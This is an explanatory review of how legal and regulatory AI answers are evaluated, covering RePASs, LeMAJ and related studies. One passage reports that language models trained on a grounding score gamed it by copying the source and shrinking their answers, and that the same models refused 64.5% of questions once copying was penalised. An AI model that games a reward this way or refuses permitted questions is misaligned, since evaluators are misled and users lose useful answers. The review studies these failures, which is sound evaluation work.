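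*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, a paper from January 2026, describes a prototype that leaves more of the judgement to the user. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and the transcript can be hundreds of pages long. An LLM extracts the key facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. Another LLM marks each fact as fully present (2), partially present (1) or missing (0) in the summary.

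In the prototype, a lawyer choosing between two summaries sees them side by side. Facts in both summaries appear in green, and facts in only one appear in blue or yellow. A separate list shows the key facts that neither summary mentions. Clicking a citation opens the relevant passage in the transcript. For a single summary, the prototype lists missing facts and flags weak citations. In one example, a summary refers to a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony supports only the amount, not the type of insurance.

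A list of the missing facts is more useful to a lawyer than a recall score of 0.7, because the lawyer can decide whether those facts matter. If the case depends on when a manager learned of a safety defect, leaving out that date may be worse than leaving out 20 details about a witness's career.

The prototype still depends on the list of facts the LLM extracts from the transcript. If the LLM fails to extract a date, the interface can't show that it's missing from the summary, and a lawyer who sees that the summary covers every listed fact may be less likely to open the transcript. The developers plan to let users add facts and mark some as vital. They set up the prototype with nine public transcripts but report no trial with lawyers, so it isn't yet clear whether the display helps people catch more omissions or only makes the comparison faster.

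## A combined score for regulatory answers and how it was gamed

Researchers in Abu Dhabi and Darmstadt built an automatic score that uses a regulation's obligations as the list of required points. They combined it with a faithfulness check and used the combined score to rank entries in a competition. Three entries scored higher than human experts, and at least one of the three consisted of copied sentences.

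### The questions and their passages

*RegNLP in Action* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ObliQA, a dataset for question answering rather than summarisation. Its 27,869 questions cover the financial rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a free economic zone in the United Arab Emirates. The rules fill 40 documents and about 640,000 words. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions from passages of the rules, and an entailment model filtered out passages that didn't fit their question. About three quarters of the questions have one source passage, and the rest have two to six.

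*Retrieval Augmented Generation on Regulatory Documents* (Chasandras, 2025) reproduces a question about what procedures a third-party provider must have for major operational and security incidents. The matching passage requires "effective incident management procedures", including ways to detect and classify such incidents. Because the model wrote each question from a passage, many are probably easier than the lost-laptop question, where the answer depends on an exception two paragraphs further down.

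Experts from ADGM checked part of the dataset. They approved 99.7% of the questions but judged only 86.85% of the answer passages relevant. Of 1,847 passages, 9.14% (about 169) were related to the question but did not directly answer it. An answer based on one of those passages could fail as Summary A did, by being faithful but about the wrong duty.

### How the score works

RePASs, short for Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score, compares an answer with the passages that a search system retrieved for the question. It has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

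- Entailment (E) measures faithfulness. An entailment model compares each sentence of the answer with each sentence of the passages. The program keeps the highest probability of support for each answer sentence and averages these.
- Contradiction (C) works the same way, using the highest probability that a passage sentence contradicts the answer sentence.
- Obligation coverage (OC) is the share of the passages' obligations that the answer includes. A classifier picks out the obligations, and a second entailment model estimates whether any one sentence of the answer implies each of them. An obligation counts as covered if the highest probability is above 0.7.

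RePASs = (E − C + OC + 1) ÷ 3

Say an answer has two sentences, with support probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and contradiction probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. E is 0.7 and C is 0.2. The passages contain four obligations, which the answer implies with probabilities of 0.95, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.10. Only the first two pass the threshold, so OC is 0.5 and the score is (0.7 − 0.2 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67.

Adding 1 and dividing by 3 keeps the result between 0 and 1. It also gives an answer with no connection to the passages a score of about 0.33, since all three parts are close to 0.

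Because the models compare single sentences, an answer that combines provisions can score badly. Under the incident-reporting rule from the first section, "A firm with ten or more employees must report a material incident within 72 hours" is helpful, but it draws on both the reporting rule and the section 9 exemption, and neither implies it alone. "A firm of eight people doesn't have to report" is also correct, but a model comparing it with "a licensed firm must report" could easily classify it as a contradiction.

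### A formula without the question

The formula doesn't include the question, so changing the question while keeping the same passages and answer wouldn't change the score. Relevance therefore depends entirely on the search. If a search for the manager's question returned only Article 33, Summary A would score well on all three parts, while Summary D, which answers the question, would score badly because Article 33 doesn't support that answer.

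The score also measures coverage only against the passages that the search returned. An answer therefore loses no points for omitting an obligation in a passage the search missed, but it does lose points for omitting one in an irrelevant passage the search returned.

### The 2025 competition

About 20 teams competed on the same data in the RIRAG-2025 shared task, part of a workshop on regulatory text in January 2025. For each question, teams had to find the ten most relevant passages and then write an answer from them. The organisers used a hidden set of 446 questions and ranked the answers by RePASs.

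A team from Athens submitted three systems, which Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024), in *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, describe. The first deliberately exploited the score. It ran RePASs's own obligation classifier on the retrieved passages, joined the obligation sentences together and submitted them as the answer. No language model wrote any of the text. It scored 0.947, which the team called "dubiously high":

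(0.986 − 0.096 + 0.951 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2.841 ÷ 3 = 0.947

The second system started from the same obligations but had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as an answer to the question. It scored 0.562, because entailment fell from 0.986 to 0.375 and coverage from 0.951 to 0.423. The rewriting may have introduced some mistakes, but contradiction barely changed, so most of the drop probably came from the entailment models' trouble with paraphrase.

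The third system seriously tried to produce readable answers. GPT-4o wrote several answers to each question, and the program kept the one with the highest RePASs score. It then deleted sentences with above-average contradiction scores and asked GPT-4o to add any missing obligations. The system scored 0.639, the highest of the entries that scored below the human experts.

| Answers | E | C | OC | RePASs |
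|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic aiDias (first place) | 0.987 | 0.062 | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| Ocean's Eleven | 0.986 | 0.065 | 0.991 | 0.971 |
| Athens, joined obligations | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Human experts | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| Athens, readable answers | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| AICOE | 0.827 | 0.254 | 0.230 | 0.601 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |
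| Athens, rewritten obligations | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |

Chasandras and colleagues label the baseline GPT-4o, but Gokhan and colleagues name the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

The readable system's lead over the baseline is weak evidence that its answers were better, because the system used RePASs to choose and revise them. The system's entailment score was much lower than the baseline's. Deleting sentences that look contradictory could also remove exceptions, for the reason given above.

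The joined obligations were also less complete than one would expect from an OC of 0.951. On the hidden questions, the Athens search found 69.4% of the relevant passages in its top ten, and the program discarded the weaker matches before extracting any obligations. The score doesn't count obligations in the missing passages. In an earlier test with GPT-4o-mini, stricter filtering had raised the team's score from 0.471 to 0.512. This may be because the remaining passages were more relevant, but fewer passages also usually mean fewer obligations to cover.

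The winning team, Malviya, Dhingra and Singh (2024), published a similar trick in *MST-R*. They pasted the retrieved passages together and used them unchanged as the answer. This scored 0.947 on ObliQA's public test set, by coincidence the same as the Athens result on the hidden set. When they removed the sentence breaks, making each answer one very long line, it still scored 0.801. Answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, scored 0.41, only slightly more than the 0.33 for an unrelated answer.

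Malviya and colleagues then had an LLM judge grade both sets of answers, this time with the question included. On a scale of 1 to 4, Llama's answers averaged 3.91 and the pasted passages 2.82, which reversed the earlier ranking. The judge wasn't given the passages to check Llama's answers against, so its scores don't show whether Llama had the rules right.

### Two scores for the human experts

The first version of the ObliQA paper gives the human experts 0.859, the figure that the Athens team used. The current version gives 0.810:

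First version: (0.837 − 0.260 + 1.000 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.859

Current version: (0.764 − 0.334 + 1.000 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.810

Coverage is the same in both, so the whole difference comes from lower entailment and higher contradiction. Gokhan and colleagues don't explain the change. They may have used different answers or processed the same ones differently. The joined obligations score higher than the experts' answers on either figure.

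But that comparison is unfair to the experts. They supplied the obligations related to each question as well as the answers, so their answers only had to cover relevant obligations, while a competition entry had to cover every obligation in the passages it used. If only half of those obligations had mattered to the question, an expert who sensibly ignored the rest would have had an OC of 0.5 and, with the other parts unchanged, a score of 0.69 instead of 0.859.

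Gokhan and colleagues presented the experts' result as an indicative upper bound for automated systems. It might be a reasonable bound for systems graded against the same hand-picked obligations, but the competition didn't grade them that way.

### Why copying is the best strategy

Malviya and colleagues prove that pasting the passages gets the highest possible score, assuming that a sentence supports and doesn't contradict itself, and that the rules don't contradict one another once the reader has the necessary context. E is then 1 because every pasted sentence has a perfect match in the source, C is 0, and OC is 1 because the answer contains every obligation. The score is (1 − 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1.

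In practice, pasted text scores slightly below perfect because entailment models make mistakes. Malviya and colleagues found pairs of passages that the model marked as contradictory when they only covered different matters. One of these pairs involved little more than a heading.

The same reasoning applies to any score that averages faithfulness and coverage of the source without measuring relevance. Rewriting a sentence in plain language can only lower its faithfulness score, and leaving out an irrelevant rule lowers coverage. A short, direct answer helps the reader, but that benefit adds nothing to the score.

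This can happen even when developers aren't cheating. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to maximise the share of sentences that a checker found supported by the source. The questions were general, not legal. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the share of supported sentences rose from 87% to 99% on one set of questions. But the share of words copied from the source rose from 39% to 73%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The answers also contained the expected facts less often than before training.

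The shrinkage makes sense because that training signal had no coverage term, so it did not penalize omissions. Adding a coverage term would discourage very short answers, but it would also further reward copying.

### Scoring well without reading the rules

RePASs is still in use. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026), Deußer, Pillai and colleagues applied the original formula to small models that a financial firm could run on its own computers. They also found a weakness unrelated to copying.

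They asked two of the models the same questions without giving them any passages, then scored the answers against the passages the models hadn't seen. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.657 without the passages and 0.668 with them, and Teuken-7B scored 0.662 and 0.673. The answers written without passages sounded plausible but misstated obligations, left out conditions and cited nothing.

Without passages, Qwen's coverage fell from 0.301 to 0.169, which alone would have lowered the combined score by about 0.04. But contradiction also fell, from 0.189 to 0.081, because a vague answer contains little that a passage could contradict, and this made up for most of the loss. The exact gaps are uncertain because the runs without passages covered only 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for Teuken, compared with 150 in the runs with passages.

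The highest score in the study, 0.735, went to a version of DeepSeek-R1 that listed obligations exhaustively. It covered 88% of them, but its entailment score was only 0.693 and its contradiction score was 0.365. A compliance officer might prefer a more cautious model with a lower total, and Deußer and colleagues point out that the combined score can't show which model is more useful.

### Repairs and what they cost

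Averaging in relevance as a fourth term wouldn't help much. Suppose the Athens team's joined obligations, which were copied text, got 0 for relevance and the organisers' baseline got a perfect 1. With the sum divided by 4 instead of 3, the joined obligations would still score higher, at 0.71 against 0.69 for the baseline.

Multiplying RePASs by relevance is stricter, but it may also fail. Converted to a scale of 0 to 1, the LLM judge's average relevance scores are about 0.61 for the pasted passages and 0.97 for Llama's answers. Multiplying these by the RePASs scores gives roughly 0.58 and 0.40, so the pasted passages still score higher. Llama's paraphrases score so low on RePASs that near-perfect relevance can't make up the difference.

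A relevance gate, like the one in FACTS Grounding, works only if the pass mark is high enough. The pasted passages averaged 2.82, close to the 3 that the judge's instructions define as "mostly helpful", so a gate that stopped only terrible answers would let many of them through. A stricter gate would also reject some good answers because of the judge's mistakes, and those answers would get no credit for what they got right.

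A length penalty takes little compute and needs no judge, but regulatory questions vary too much for a single limit. Of the 446 hidden questions, 182 had one relevant passage and four had six. A limit that suits the first group would penalise complete answers to the second. It would also encourage writers to drop conditions that compliance officers need.

Penalising irrelevant content directly is better. If an answer pastes ten obligations and the question requires two of them, its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1, for an F1 of 0.33. But someone has to decide which obligations each question requires, which would remove much of the appeal of a reference-free score, and Gokhan and colleagues already had trouble finding enough experts to check the dataset. Still, a few hundred questions with their required obligations listed would probably be more useful for comparing systems than 27,869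 without them.

When Pham and colleagues penalised copying during training, Qwen3.5-9B copied much less, but it refused 64.5% of the questions, and 67.4% of its sentences added nothing to the question. Their own method rewards only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question and that the source supports. Across their tests, this method typically cut the error rate in the models' own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones.

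That method would need changes for legal text. Lawyers sometimes want the exact words of a test, and a sentence that quotes them would get no credit. The method also doesn't check whether a new, supported sentence is relevant, so a well-paraphrased version of Summary A could get full credit.

Deußer and colleagues recommend against ranking systems on RePASs alone, and report its three parts separately. This requires no extra calculation, though it leaves developers without one overall number for a leaderboard. Separate scores would have shown that the readable Athens answers had low entailment, and they reveal the poor coverage of answers written without passages. They wouldn't have exposed the joined obligations, which scored very well on all three parts, so a separate relevance score is still necessary.

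Malviya and colleagues also tested a revised score, RePASs-N, which compares groups of neighbouring sentences instead of single ones. With groups of four, Llama's score rose from 0.41 to 0.49 because the entailment model had more context. This should help with rules spread over several sentences, but the formula still omits the question, and an answer that just pastes the passages still gets the best score.

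An easier precaution works with any of these scores. Before using one, a developer can calculate it for two sets of deliberately bad answers: the retrieved passages pasted in unchanged, and answers a model wrote without seeing the passages. Deußer and colleagues recommend publishing the second comparison alongside any results. If either set scores close to the system under test, a high score isn't good evidence that the system answers questions well.

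## A grader modelled on how lawyers review answers

RePASs was designed around what a program could calculate without seeing the question. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and Robin AI, a start-up that sold AI tools for contracts, instead began by asking four lawyers how they check an answer. The most senior lawyer had been qualified for five years. Their paper, *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, reproduces the lawyers' replies.

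The first lawyer compares each sentence of the answer with the matching part of the contract. The second looks for key elements, so if a clause has five exceptions, the answer should include all five. The third asks whether the answer directly addresses the question, then clicks through the citations to check the facts, and finally searches the contract by keyword for anything missing. The fourth gave a long checklist that includes gaps in the analysis, how provisions and definitions affect each other, and citation style.

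Enguehard and colleagues turned these replies into one procedure that breaks the answer into assertions, checks each against the contract, decides whether the correct ones are relevant, and looks for critical omissions. None of the four described exactly that procedure. Only the third explicitly asked whether the answer addresses the question, and did so first, for the answer as a whole. LeMAJ checks relevance after the facts, one assertion at a time.

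### From tags to scores

LeMAJ grades answers to questions about contracts, not summaries in the narrow sense. An LLM judge receives the contract, the question, the answer and, optionally, an expert's model answer. A single prompt tells it to do the following:

1. Split the answer into self-contained claims, which the paper calls "Legal Data Points".
2. Mark a point as incorrect if it contains a factual error or something invented.
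3. Mark each remaining point as irrelevant if it doesn't bear on the question, and as correct if it does.
4. Add a new point, marked as missing, for each critical omission.

The program then counts the tags:

Correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

Precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant)

Recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing)

The paper calls its F1 score "relevance", though F1 combines precision and recall and so also measures completeness. LeMAJ's "correctness" is closer to faithfulness, because the judge checks the answer against the contract, not the law.

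The formulas would grade the four lost-laptop summaries as follows, assuming the judge makes no mistakes and reads the manager's question narrowly. F1 counts as 0 when nothing is correct, and a dash means the formula gives 0 ÷ 0.

| Summary | Tags | Correctness | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: notifying the regulator | 3 irrelevant, 3 missing | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: telling customers, with the law wrong | 2 incorrect, 3 missing | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
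| C: telling customers, without the exception | 2 correct, 2 missing | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| D: telling customers, with the exception | 3 correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A, C and D all got perfect scores on the faithfulness check, but F1 ranks them in the right order. However, C's recall overstates how complete it is. C covers only one of the three required points, but its sentence about plain language also counts as correct, which raises recall from 1/3 to 2/4. A writer could raise recall further by adding other accurate, relevant details while still leaving out the two missing points.

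### When the exception counts as irrelevant

The paper's own example shows how much depends on the tags. Someone asks about the payment terms in a master service agreement, a contract that sets general terms for later orders. The answer makes three points, and the evaluation adds a fourth:

| Point | Tag |
|---|---|
| Payment terms depend on the schedule in the applicable Statement of Services. | Correct |
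| The customer must pay an invoice within 45 days of receiving it. | Correct |
| The order form may set different payment terms. | Irrelevant |
| Late payment can lead to suspension of the services, unless the parties are in dispute. | Missing |

Correctness is 2 ÷ 2, or 1. Precision and recall are both 2 ÷ 3, so F1 is also 0.67.

Many lawyers would reject the "irrelevant" tag. If the order form gives the customer 14 days, anyone who relies on the 45-day rule will pay late. One could defend the tag because the clause only points to another document and doesn't give a payment term, but the first point does the same and counts as correct.

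Splitting the answer caused part of the problem. In the original sentence, payment is due in 45 days "unless otherwise specified" on the order form. Splitting off that condition makes the deadline look absolute and the exception look incidental. Tan and colleagues' rule of keeping conditional sentences whole would have prevented this.

Deleting the exception would then raise the answer's score, even though the exception protects the customer. Precision would rise to 1 and F1 to 0.80. If the exception were tagged as correct, F1 would be 0.86, and deleting it would lower the score.

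The "missing" tag is debatable too. Suspension is a consequence of not paying, so a strict reader might not call it a payment term. Whoever tagged the example seems to have read the question narrowly for the order form and broadly for suspension. If the exception were counted as correct and suspension weren't required, the same answer would get a perfect score.

Enguehard and colleagues acknowledge that relevance is subjective, and say they can make the judge stricter or more lenient by changing the prompt. A firm could adjust the prompt to match its own lawyers' preferences, as long as those lawyers agree with each other.

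### The contracts and the answers

The main tests used two sets of questions. Robin AI's own set covers nine types of contract, from leases to non-disclosure agreements. Subject experts wrote its questions and model answers. The paper gives the set's size as 1,000 question-and-answer pairs in the text and 959 in a table. The team also used this set to develop LeMAJ, so it isn't an independent test.

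The other set came from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks for language models. The team picked twelve contracts at random, and its in-house lawyers chose 150 questions, favouring the harder ones. The model that wrote the answers made few errors, so people wrote 20 more that were incorrect or partly incorrect, bringing the total to 170 answers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other answers, and a later version of the same model judged them. Enguehard and colleagues used two versions because a model may favour its own output. This precaution is sensible, but closely related models may still miss the same errors. Both versions date from 2024, so a current model might be a much better judge.

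Lawyers graded each answer as a whole from 1 to 5, once for correctness and once for relevance, and the team converted the grades to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

### How closely the scores matched the lawyers' grades

The table gives the Pearson correlation between each automatic score and the lawyers' grades. The accuracy, in brackets, is how often the score, rounded down to the nearest quarter, equalled the lawyer's grade. The last row shows the reference-based score, such as ROUGE or BERTScore, with the highest correlation in each column.

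| Score | Relevance, Robin AI | Relevance, LegalBench | Correctness, Robin AI | Correctness, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeMAJ | 0.370 (50%) | 0.354 (35%) | 0.259 (95%) | 0.700 (88%) |
| DeepEval answer relevancy | 0.000 (37%) | 0.079 (45%) | | |
| DeepEval faithfulness | 0.053 (48%) | −0.130 (41%) | | |
| DeepEval correctness | | | 0.077 (43%) | 0.018 (24%) |
| DeepEval hallucination | | | 0.080 (4%) | −0.001 (14%) |
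| Best reference-based score | 0.174 (2%) | 0.248 (8%) | 0.164 (1%) | 0.203 (7%) |

LeMAJ had the highest correlation in every column and didn't need a model answer. But its correlation with the lawyers' relevance grades, 0.37, is still low. Squaring that figure shows that LeMAJ's scores account for only about 14% of the variation in those grades.

Both DeepEval scores were more accurate than LeMAJ at grading relevance on LegalBench. Enguehard and colleagues attribute this to DeepEval giving nearly every answer close to full marks and to the lawyers rating 48.2% of answers fully relevant. A program that always gave full marks would have been right that often, making it more accurate than all three. The rounding also lowered LeMAJ's accuracy, because an F1 of 0.86 becomes 0.75 even if the lawyer gave full marks.

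Accuracy on correctness has the same problem. According to the paper, more than 90% of the answers were typically fully correct. If all 150 of the model's LegalBench answers were correct, a program that gave full marks to all 170 would be 88% accurate, the same as LeMAJ.

### An uneven comparison with DeepEval

The lawyers' relevance grade covered both whether the answer was relevant and whether it had any critical omissions. DeepEval's relevancy score ignores omissions, so it would give Summary C full marks, while a lawyer using this definition would mark C down. LeMAJ checks for omissions, which gives it an advantage in matching the lawyers' grades even if it is no better at recognising irrelevant statements.

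That advantage was probably large. Of 2,144 points that lawyers tagged in Robin AI's data, 857 were missing and 362 were irrelevant. A fairer test would compare LeMAJ's precision and DeepEval's score with the share of each answer that lawyers marked as irrelevant.

The team compared DeepEval's faithfulness score with the relevance grades, which was an even less suitable comparison. The correlations of 0.053 and −0.130 are what one would expect if faithful answers can be irrelevant or incomplete, although neither is significantly different from zero. The team didn't report how the score compared with the lawyers' correctness grades, which would have been a more natural test.

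DeepEval's prompt for correctness described the model as a legal expert, listed the documents it had and included the instruction "Evaluate the correctness of the answer". LeMAJ's prompt, by contrast, defined each tag. The comparison therefore can't show whether LeMAJ did better because it split the answers or because its instructions to the judge were clearer. The team could have tested this by giving LeMAJ's definitions to a judge that graded each answer as a whole.

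### Correlations that depend on a few answers

When almost every answer is correct, how the judge grades a few answers can determine its correlation with the lawyers. Suppose 98 of 100 answers are correct and two are wrong. A judge that marks those two wrong and the rest correct has a correlation of 1 with the lawyers. If it misses one of the wrong answers, the correlation falls to 0.70, although it still grades 99 answers correctly.

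The 20 handwritten answers reduced this problem on LegalBench by adding errors for the judge to find. LeMAJ's correlation of 0.700 there is good evidence that it can tell some wrong answers from right ones. But most of the wrong answers were probably the handwritten ones, and an error planted on purpose may be easier to spot than one a model makes. On Robin AI's contracts, which had no planted errors, the correlation was 0.259. Neither figure reliably shows how well LeMAJ would find errors in ordinary use.

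The paper's experiments with smaller judges show another effect of having so few errors. Lawyers had marked only 24 of the 2,144 points as incorrect. When the team trained Haiku, a smaller and cheaper Claude model, on lawyers' tags, one version's agreement with the lawyers rose from 0.48 to 0.82, even though it marked no points as incorrect.

Adding answers with planted errors to the training data produced 23 "incorrect" tags, while the match fell slightly, to 0.81. The highest match, 0.854, came from a majority vote among three models, which marked only one point as incorrect. Choosing a judge by overall match alone would therefore have meant choosing one that almost never reports an error. Another voting method, which gave priority to "incorrect" tags, marked 20 points as incorrect and still matched at 0.845. It seems a better choice for contract review, although a total similar to the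 lawyers' doesn't prove that it marked the same points.

### Do lawyers agree more when they mark each point?

Two lawyers graded the 150 LegalBench answers both on the 5-point scale and by tagging points that LeMAJ had already separated. The published agreement figures appear to be the share of answers on which the lawyers' scores matched, since each figure corresponds to a whole number of answers.

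| Method | Same correctness score | Same relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| Grading the whole answer | 0.77 (115 of 150) | 0.53 (80 of 150) |
| Tagging each point | 0.88 (132 of 150) | 0.54 (81 of 150) |

Tagging produced 17 more matches on correctness but only one more on relevance. Enguehard and colleagues say this is because relevance is subjective, usually depends on the task and has no industry standard. They argue that tags are still useful because they show exactly which points a reviewer considered irrelevant.

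The improvement on correctness may partly result from the scoring. On the 5-point scale, one lawyer might give a slightly vague answer 1 while another gives it 0.75. With tags, both scores are 1 unless one of them marks a point as incorrect. More answers can therefore get full marks from both lawyers, even if the lawyers agree no more often on which answers contain errors.

A statistic that corrects for chance would help test this, but it can mislead when nearly all the grades are the same. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether citations supported the propositions they were cited for. On one dataset, Fleiss' kappa was −0.07, while Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided grades, was 0.85. For the LeMAJ test, a table of how often each lawyer gave each score would be more informative than either statistic alone.

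Using LeMAJ's points also hides some of its mistakes. The team reviewed 212 errors by the judge:

- In 90, it was too lenient about the level of detail.
- In 44, it gave a point the wrong tag.
- In 41, it left out a point that was in the answer.
- In 34, it split a point that the lawyers had kept whole.
- In 3, it added a point from nowhere.

The paper attributes 34 of these errors, or 16%, to differences in splitting. Adding the points that the judge left out brings the total to 75, or 35%. Lawyers who grade a prepared list may not notice that a point is missing from it, and two lawyers can agree on every grade even when the list is incomplete. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a tool for checking the claims in AI-written legal answers, reports the same limit in its test with two law-trained annotators.

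One example in the paper shows a disagreement over relevance. The question was which parts of a licence agreement, if any, a lawyer should review to establish its effective date. The answer made four points: the contract doesn't define an effective date, the parties made the agreement on 24 August 1995, the licence began on 1 August 1995, and a lawyer should review the discrepancy. LeMAJ marked all four as correct and gave the answer a relevance score of 1. A lawyer marked only the 1 August date as correct and the rest as irrelevant, which gave a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40.

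The question was what a lawyer should review, and two conflicting dates are a good reason for a review, though the lawyer may have wanted only the date. Treating the lawyer's grade as the right answer would mean counting LeMAJ's more cautious reading as a mistake.

These disagreements also make LeMAJ's relevance results harder to interpret. On LegalBench, it matched the lawyers' relevance grades 35% of the time, while the two lawyers matched each other 53% of the time when grading whole answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because LeMAJ's figure includes the 20 handwritten answers and is affected by the rounding. A better model might narrow the gap, but it can't match both lawyers on an answer they grade differently.

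### Skipping human review

LeMAJ's commercial purpose is to let lawyers skip reviewing answers that are probably fine. An answer could skip review if its correctness score was 1 and its relevance score was at least 0.80 on Robin AI's contracts or 0.85 on LegalBench.

On LegalBench, 51 of the 150 answers passed. The paper estimates that skipping these would cut one lawyer's review from 8.25 hours to 5.45 and another's from 7.55 to 4.98, a saving of about a third. These estimates are the original times multiplied by the share of answers still to review. If the answers that passed were easier to review than the rest, the real saving would be smaller.

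The paper claims time savings of up to 50% on Robin AI's contracts, but that figure is for non-disclosure agreements. For limited partnership agreements, only about 14% of answers passed. Adding up the approximate hours for all nine contract types gives a drop from 107 to 74, or 31%. A month later, Robin AI's *Earning Your Confidence* (2025) reported savings of about 80% on its own data and 50% on LegalBench, but gave no new results to explain the higher figures.

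Lawyers who checked the cleared LegalBench answers gave them an average of 0.96 for correctness and 0.86 for relevance. Enguehard and colleagues consider this close to LeMAJ's scores. But across 51 answers, an average of 0.96 could mean that two are completely wrong or that about eight are "mostly correct". A firm that skipped the review would need to know which was true, because nobody would check those answers before a client relied on them.

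### The company behind the study, and what came after

Both employers had a commercial interest in the results. Robin AI sold a legal assistant built on AWS services, and AWS offered it through its online marketplace, according to Amazon's *Robin AI Brings the Power of Generative AI to Its Legal Assistant*. Robin AI had promoted the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that judged the answers, as a base for its product. These interests don't make the results wrong, but outsiders can't check the tests on Robin AI's private contracts, though the team released its points for part of the LegalBench set.

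The research team has since broken up. Robin AI was put up for distressed sale in October 2025, the month the paper first appeared, after failing to raise funding. The legal services provider Scissero bought its managed services team (Legal IT Insider's *Scissero’s acquisition of Robin AI*). Microsoft hired at least 18 former employees, including two of the paper's authors, Carina Negreanu and Diana Mincu (Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees Into Fold*, 2026). Two more authors, Joseph Enguehard and Kitty Boxall, also moved to Microsoft (*Microsoft Absorbs Former Robin AI Engineers Into Word Team*).

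The LeMAJ paper announced further work on detecting incorrect and missing information, but no later version seems to have appeared, and no one seems to have published a replication. *LAMUS* (2026), a paper about a collection of arguments from US case law, mentions LeMAJ as related work, and *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, cites it.

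## How closely automated graders agree with human legal reviewers

LeMAJ's scores correlated with lawyers' grades at up to 0.70 for correctness but no more than 0.37 for relevance. Two lawyers gave the same relevance score only about half the time. These figures come from one grader on one kind of document, but five other studies have also compared an LLM judge with people on legal text.

Only one of the five papers is about summaries in the narrow sense. In *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), models wrote the heading for a section of a US Supreme Court brief, which means summarising the section's argument in a sentence. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) graded answers to questions about South Korean fire-safety rules. In the other three, models drafted legal reasoning. They wrote Chinese appeal judgments in *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues,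 2026). *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a Polish exam in which candidates write a ruling. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, GPT-5.4 assessed cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

| What people judged | Study and task | Human reviewers | Sample | Result for the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness together | Chae and colleagues: fire-safety answers | Two of the authors, without specialist legal training | Not given | 88.3% raw agreement |
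| Correct outcome | Yang and colleagues: appeal judgments | Four legal experts | 50 cases | Spearman 0.77 |
| Reasoning | Same | Same | Same | Spearman 0.71 |
| Use of the law | Same | Same | Same | Spearman 0.63 |
| Facts | Same | Same | Same | Spearman 0.45 |
| Completeness: is the step there? | *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*: human rights assessments | Three senior law students | 22 cases | 96% to 98% raw agreement |
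| Completeness: how thorough is it? | Same | Same | Same | Spearman 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Conciseness | Same | Same | Same | Spearman 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Overall quality | Woo and colleagues: headings for briefs | One author, an attorney, who graded the ratings | 10 headings | Average fairness of 4.6 out of 5, against 2.4 to 4.2 for human raters |
| Overall quality | Karp and colleagues: exam rulings | The official examining committee | Three models | Grades "often diverged" |

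In the last column, the 98% near the middle is weaker evidence for the judges than the 88.3% at the top because of how the scores were spread. It would therefore be a mistake to read the column as a ranking.

### Correctness

In a Chinese appeal, the court can re-examine the facts and accept new evidence. Yang and colleagues asked models to write the appeal judgment from the first judgment and any new facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored each draft from 0 to 5 on four criteria, using the real judgment as a guide. Four legal experts scored a random 50 cases, and the correlations between their scores and DeepSeek-V3.2's ranged from 0.45 to 0.77.

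The 0.77 is for whether the draft reached the right outcome, and a rule in the instructions probably raised it. If the draft upholds a judgment that the real court reversed, or reverses one it upheld, the judge must give the draft 0. Suppose two graders follow this rule on ten drafts, and both give 0 to the same four. One grader gives the remaining six 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the other gives them 3, 5, 4, 4, 5 and 3. Their scores for those six are uncorrelated, but Spearman's coefficient for all ten is 0.79. A high figure here may therefore mean only that both graders could tell whether the draft and the court decided the case the same way.

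Even that is uncertain, because the paper also reports a kappa of 0.452 between the judge and the experts for reversals. If both outcomes were equally common, they would have agreed on about 73% of cases, which is low for a question with two possible answers. The kappa is also hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.77, and Yang and colleagues don't explain what it compares.

The lowest correlation, 0.45, is for the facts, the criterion closest to faithfulness, but its scale also measures completeness. A draft that invents facts gets 0 or 1, and one that leaves out the new evidence gets 2 or 3. Two experts who both notice a missing document could still disagree about how much it matters. The paper doesn't report how well the four experts agreed with each other, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from the automated judge.

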